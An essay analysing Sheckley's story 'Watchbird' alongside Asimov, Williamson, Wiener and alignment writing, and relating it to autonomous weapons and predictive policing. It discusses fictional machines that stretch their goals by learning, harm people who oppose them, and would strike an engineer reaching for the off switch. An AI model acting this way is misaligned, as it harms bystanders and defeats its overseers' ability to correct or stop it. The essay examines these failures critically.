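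According to the police captain, scientists tried an early detector in a few police stations, but officers couldn't get to the crime in time, so the scientists built the watchbirds. He has also read the watchbirds' test results. These tests apparently measured how well the machines stopped murderers, and a short trial might have looked excellent, as the first weeks of full service did. But Macintyre had worked on the original watchbird six years earlier, and the factories then waited months for the President's approval. In that time the makers could have flown a few dozen learning watchbirds over one town with a slaughterhouse and a hospital.

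Jesse Willis of SFFaudio agrees that the story is "nothing like plausible" but argues that Sheckley's subject is what makes a killing a murder, not technology. This is a fair defense of the episodes with the surgeon and the fly. It is a weaker defense of the two meetings, which are much less interesting if the people in them are merely fools. The Hawks are easier to believe in than the watchbirds, since people in an emergency often leave out safeguards that would take time. The police captain takes the story's one sensible precaution by keeping a skeleton crew in Homicide until he sees how the watchbirds do, and he later needs all his men back.

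### Who takes responsibility

Before the second meeting begins, the president of Monroe announces that the manufacturers do not feel responsible. It was a government project, he says, so the government must accept the responsibility, "both moral and financial." Gelsen finds this hard to accept from men who were happy to take the credit a few weeks earlier. Later, with a prayer, he sends the government the several dozen lawsuits on his own desk.

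Still, Gelsen accepts more blame than anyone else. Early on he compares himself to the inventor of dynamite, who he says thought people would use it only to blow up tree stumps. When Macintyre points out that Gelsen didn't invent the watchbird, Gelsen answers that he feels morally responsible because he manufactures it. By the end he tells Macintyre, "It's me. It's everyone." This is generous but not quite fair, because not everyone testified in favor of the learning circuits, called them foolproof or ordered watchbirds for every town at once.

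Wiener warned that anyone who throws his responsibility onto a machine will find that responsibility "coming back seated on the whirlwind." He added that bureaus, armies and corporations can also be such machines, with people as their cogs. The watchbird program uses people this way from the start. Gelsen looks after cost and production and lets the engineers worry about how the watchbird works, Macintyre builds it without forming an opinion of it, and the representative passes on the President's orders.

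## How the story compares with other early warnings, and who has cited it

Readers of science fiction in 1953 already knew about helpful machines that go wrong. Isaac Asimov stated his Laws of Robotics in March 1942, and Jack Williamson's novelette "With Folded Hands" appeared in July 1947. Wiener returned to the subject in *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964). In all three writers' work, the machines do what people told them to do. The three give different reasons why this turns out badly, and Sheckley gives another.

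### Rules that stay the same

Asimov's First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. The Second Law makes the robot obey people unless that would break the First, and the Third makes it protect itself as far as the other two allow. Asimov's stories put robots in situations where these laws conflict or leave a gap. In "Runaround" (1942), two men on Mercury casually send a robot to fetch selenium from a pool that could damage it. Because the robot is expensive, its makers have strengthened its Third Law. At a certain distance from the pool, the weak order and the strong self-protection balance, so the robot circles it. In "Liar!" (1941), a robot can hurt people either by telling them the truth or by hiding it. AISafety.info's *How do fictional stories illustrate AI misalignment* points out that the First Law gives no guidance on how to choose.

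The First Law avoids two of the worst faults in the watchbirds' condition two. It protects human beings rather than living organisms in general, so a robot following it would not defend a fly. It also covers inaction as well as action, so the robot could not ignore a famine. The robot also could not have killed the hired gunman Greco.

Williamson's machines, the humanoids, have a single Prime Directive, "to serve and obey and guard men from harm." They follow it so thoroughly that people must give up driving and carpenter's tools because both are dangerous. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas about the dangers of AI, notes that the humanoids lobotomize people who resist. He classes the story as "perverse instantiation", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for achieving a goal in a way that defeats what the people who set it wanted. The directive also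 tells the humanoids to obey, but they always put guarding people first. Their inventor, Sledge, had made the directive impossible to change because he did not trust other people with it, and he later tries and fails to destroy the humanoids with a new weapon.

Williamson's humanoids succeed at their task, leaving everyone safe and with nothing left to do. Sheckley's watchbirds never succeed for long, and people are soon in more danger of murder than before. Williamson's warning was easy to overlook. In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good, whom Muehlhauser quotes, expected machines to design ever better machines. He thought the important thing would be to give them the aim of serving human beings, which is more or less the aim the humanoids have.

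The table below puts Asimov's and Williamson's machines into four scenes from "Watchbird". The second and third columns are guesses based on the rules each author gives his machines.

| Scene | Robot under Asimov's Laws | Williamson's humanoid | Watchbird |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greco takes aim at a stranger | Disarms him | Disarms him, then operates on his brain | Shocks him until he dies |
| A surgeon starts an incision | Probably allows it, since the patient could die without it | Takes the scalpel and operates | Drives the surgeon away |
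| A man fishes to feed his family | Leaves him alone | Takes the hook away and serves dinner | Stops him |
| Jackson pulls over for a nap | Leaves him alone | Would never have let him drive | Won't let him turn off the engine |

Wiener took his example from W. W. Jacobs's horror story "The Monkey's Paw" (1902), which the complexity scientist Samuel Arbesman retells in an essay on Wiener. A family wishes on a magic paw for £200. Factory machinery then crushes their son to death, and his employer sends them £200. Wiener thought a machine could grant wishes in this way. A machine set to win a war game will pursue victory even if that means exterminating its own side, unless its definition of victory includes survival.

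Condition two and the order to build the Hawks are both wishes of this kind. The government asked for the watchbirds to be destroyed but did not specify that everything else should be spared. In Jacobs's story, the father wishes his son alive again, changes his mind, and uses the last wish to send him back to the grave. The government also tries to undo one wish with another, but it words the second as carelessly as the first.

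According to Arbesman, Wiener's answer was feedback, some process for getting the machine to understand what people intended. The watchbirds share information with one another very well, but people have no way to tell them anything.

### A definition that changes after release

Asimov's robot circles the pool under the same laws it left the factory with, the humanoids never amend the Prime Directive, and the paw grants the wish exactly as the family made it. In each case, a careful person could in principle have foreseen the trouble by thinking hard enough about the words. The watchbirds' makers have a harder task, because the learning circuits keep changing what the words cover. However carefully they studied condition two, they could not have predicted from it that the watchbirds would one day defend a radio.

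Asimov imagined this before Sheckley did. In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), the Machines that manage the world economy have come to read the First Law as protecting humanity as a whole, and they quietly damage the careers of a few people who oppose them. Asimov took the idea further in *Robots and Empire* (1985), where, according to Timelines' *Timeline of AI safety*, a robot programs itself with a "Zeroth Law" that puts humanity ahead of any single person. But Asimov's machines extend their rule only once, by an argument that a person could follow and might even accept, while the watchbirds keep extending theirs, using each extension as a premise for the next.

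A more recent classification shows how unusual this was. Sergeev and Sergeeva (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and humans*, a Russian-language paper from Kazan, sort fictional AIs into five models:

- entirely friendly, like the computer Mike in Robert Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress*
- friendly with built-in ethical limits, like Asimov's robots
- neutral and barely interested in people, like Stanisław Lem's Golem XIV
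- pursuing goals that diverge from humanity's, like the computer HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey*
- openly hostile, like the machines in *The Terminator*

The watchbirds start out close to the second model but move away from it. They are not hostile and, unlike some machines in the fourth group, they never hide anything. Sergeev and Sergeeva remark that Asimov's robots do not evolve, at least not at the speed that today's theorists expect of AI. The watchbirds evolve at something like that speed and would have made a useful sixth case. The paper doesn't mention Sheckley, which is a little surprising, since Foster says that Sheckley's satire gave him significant stature in the Soviet Union.

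### Who has cited "Watchbird"

Most of the people who have cited the story are bloggers and columnists, usually with a particular piece of news in mind. On February 15, 2013, Boing Boing posted a reader's link to the Project Gutenberg text and described it as a nightmare about using armed drones to solve all our problems. The post quotes the scene in which Gelsen objects to the learning circuits. One commenter compared the widening definition of murder to mission creep and added, sarcastically, that no human bureaucracy would do such a thing unless it meant a bigger budget. The Late Enlightenment's review came out the same year.

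In a July 2022 column, Foster wrote that he could see the point of Axon's Taser drone. The police could send it through a broken window or down a hallway to deal with an active shooter, or with somebody waving a knife in a mental health crisis, without risking anyone else's life. He thought much of its power would be intimidation, because a suspect facing a drone has nobody to yell at or argue with. He worried about a version without an operator, and about one with something deadlier than a Taser. Axon had announced the drone that June as a way to stop mass shootings. It paused the project within days, amid objections from its own AI ethics board, and most of the board resigned. In "Watchbird", Gelsen has similar doubts and thinks about leaving the watchbird business, but stays.

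Since then a few writers have connected the story with AI in general. Pullman drew three lessons from it in 2020. Thaer, who found the story by chance, relates it to generative AI in *A 1953 Sci-Fi Story Predicted Today's Hottest AI Topics* and quotes Gelsen's plea not to use machines "as judges and teachers and fathers." The reviewer at Theory and Practice, who read it on a friend's recommendation, calls it timely and far more cogent than current commentary on AI.

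No one who works on AI alignment is known to have cited "Watchbird." Alignment researchers usually choose older or more famous fables. AISafety.info uses King Midas, the Sorcerer's Apprentice, genies and golems to illustrate wishes that come true too literally, then turns to Asimov and the movies. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders, made up his own example in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, in which a man asks a device to get his mother out of a burning building, and the building explodes and throws her clear. These stories are quicker to tell than Sheckley's and make the point about literal wishes just as well, but none of them covers a wish whose meaning changes after the machine has started to grant it.

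The histories of the field leave the story out too. Muehlhauser's timeline runs from 1863 to 1993 and covers only significant new ideas. When a commenter suggested adding *The Terminator*, he replied that he couldn't think of a new idea it had introduced. "Watchbird" has a better claim to inclusion because none of his entries is about a machine that changes the meaning of its goal by learning, although he lists "The Evitable Conflict" as further reading under Williamson. Timelines is meant to cover important fiction before 2000 as comprehensively as possible, beginning with the Golem of Chełm in the seventeenth century, but it has no entries between Alan Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence and a 1960 article by Wiener.

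The largest list is in *SciFi-Benchmark* (Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani, 2025), which used a language model to name 824 works in which a robot or AI makes an ethical or unethical decision. The model then described those decisions from memory and turned them into test questions. The list includes *Family Guy* and many works by Asimov, but neither Sheckley nor Williamson appears among its television and fiction entries. Their absence is only a rough sign of how seldom people discuss "Watchbird" in connection with AI, because the list contains duplicates and the model got some of the plots wrong.

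The researchers wanted to know whether current AI would behave better than fictional AI, and it did. People approved of 21.2 percent of the decisions in the stories, compared with 79.4 percent of the model's own choices and 95.8 percent when it also had a written set of rules. The model had written these rules based on the same kind of fiction. One early rule, based on Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, forbids violence against humans "unless in immediate self-defense." Sermanet and colleagues cite it as an example of a rule that fiction has biased toward conflict, and they describe a process for amending such rules. "Watchbird" suggests another reason to amend this one, since a watchbird that believed it was alive could follow the rule and still knock out the engineer who reached for its switch.

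The mathematician Marcia Ascher came close to Sheckley's subject in *Fictional Computers and Their Themes* (1962), an early survey that sorted several dozen computer stories for the magazine *Computers and Automation*. One of her themes is "Literal Fulfilment", in which people get into trouble because computers take instructions literally. In "Dumb Waiter", the system that runs an evacuated city gets in the way when its people try to come home. Ascher doesn't discuss "Watchbird", probably because she left out robots and other machines that move around freely. She thought literal-mindedness was less dangerous than people overlooking part of the problem they were analyzing, especially where human psychology was involved. In Sheckley's story, Macintyre reaches the same conclusion only after the watchbirds have been released.

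Ascher also describes an allegory, "The Maker of Computing Machines", whose computers can judge their own success and modify their goals. The current series is inventing weapons, and its maker realizes that the next will need the goal of benevolence. This is closer to "Watchbird" than anything else in her survey, though the watchbirds keep the same goal throughout and change only their interpretation of what it covers.

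### Armed drones and crime prediction

How well the story fits armed drones depends on who chooses the target. Several Boing Boing commenters objected in 2013 that the military drones then in the news were flown remotely by people, who decided when to kill. Another replied that the United States was already spending hundreds of millions of dollars on the X-47B, an experimental drone that could fly itself. Axon's drone would also have had an operator. Robert Sparrow, in *Robots and Respect*, counts a weapon as autonomous if people can leave it to identify possible targets and choose which to attack. The watchbirds and the Hawks both meet this definition, and the story is a fair warning that once such weapons are in the air, a bystander's safety depends on how well somebody defined a target beforehand. The analogy is weaker in other ways. Armies want weapons that kill, so the Hawk is a closer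 match than the watchbird. Designers of autonomous weapons also generally settle what counts as a target before launch, and a commander would have little use for a weapon that revised the list in flight and sent the changes to all the others. Governments have discussed limits on autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. They gave a group of experts until the convention's review conference in November 2026 to work out the elements of an agreement, and no treaty is in force yet.

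The story fits predictive policing less well. Andrejevic (2017), in *To Preempt a Thief*, defines this as using data mining to predict and preempt crime. People who write about it usually cite *Minority Report*, the 2002 film of a Philip K. Dick story in which police arrest people for murders they have not yet committed. spiked's *Philip K Dick's nightmares are becoming our reality* (2025) does so, and so does *The Pitfalls of Predictive Policing in the Minority Report*. Dick's story is the closer match because a risk score estimates what somebody might do months or years from now, while a watchbird prevents murder, as SFFaudio puts it, "at the point of action". Dinelli has his gun out before a watchbird stops him. In April 2025 the civil liberties group Statewatch revealed that Britain's Ministry of Justice was studying whether official records could identify people likely to kill. The ministry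 said that the project was only research, based on data about convicted offenders, and that it would publish a report. Critics of predictive policing also complain that it repeats the racial bias in old police records, whereas a watchbird does not identify the people it watches. "Watchbird" is more relevant to the rights of the person stopped. In a discussion of the film, TeachPrivacy argues that a crime requires both an act and a state of mind, and that people have no way to contest a prediction about themselves. In "Watchbird", a policeman asks how a murder can be a crime if the machine prevents it, another wonders whether anyone will arrest the man, and the captain says he doesn't know how "they're going to work that out".
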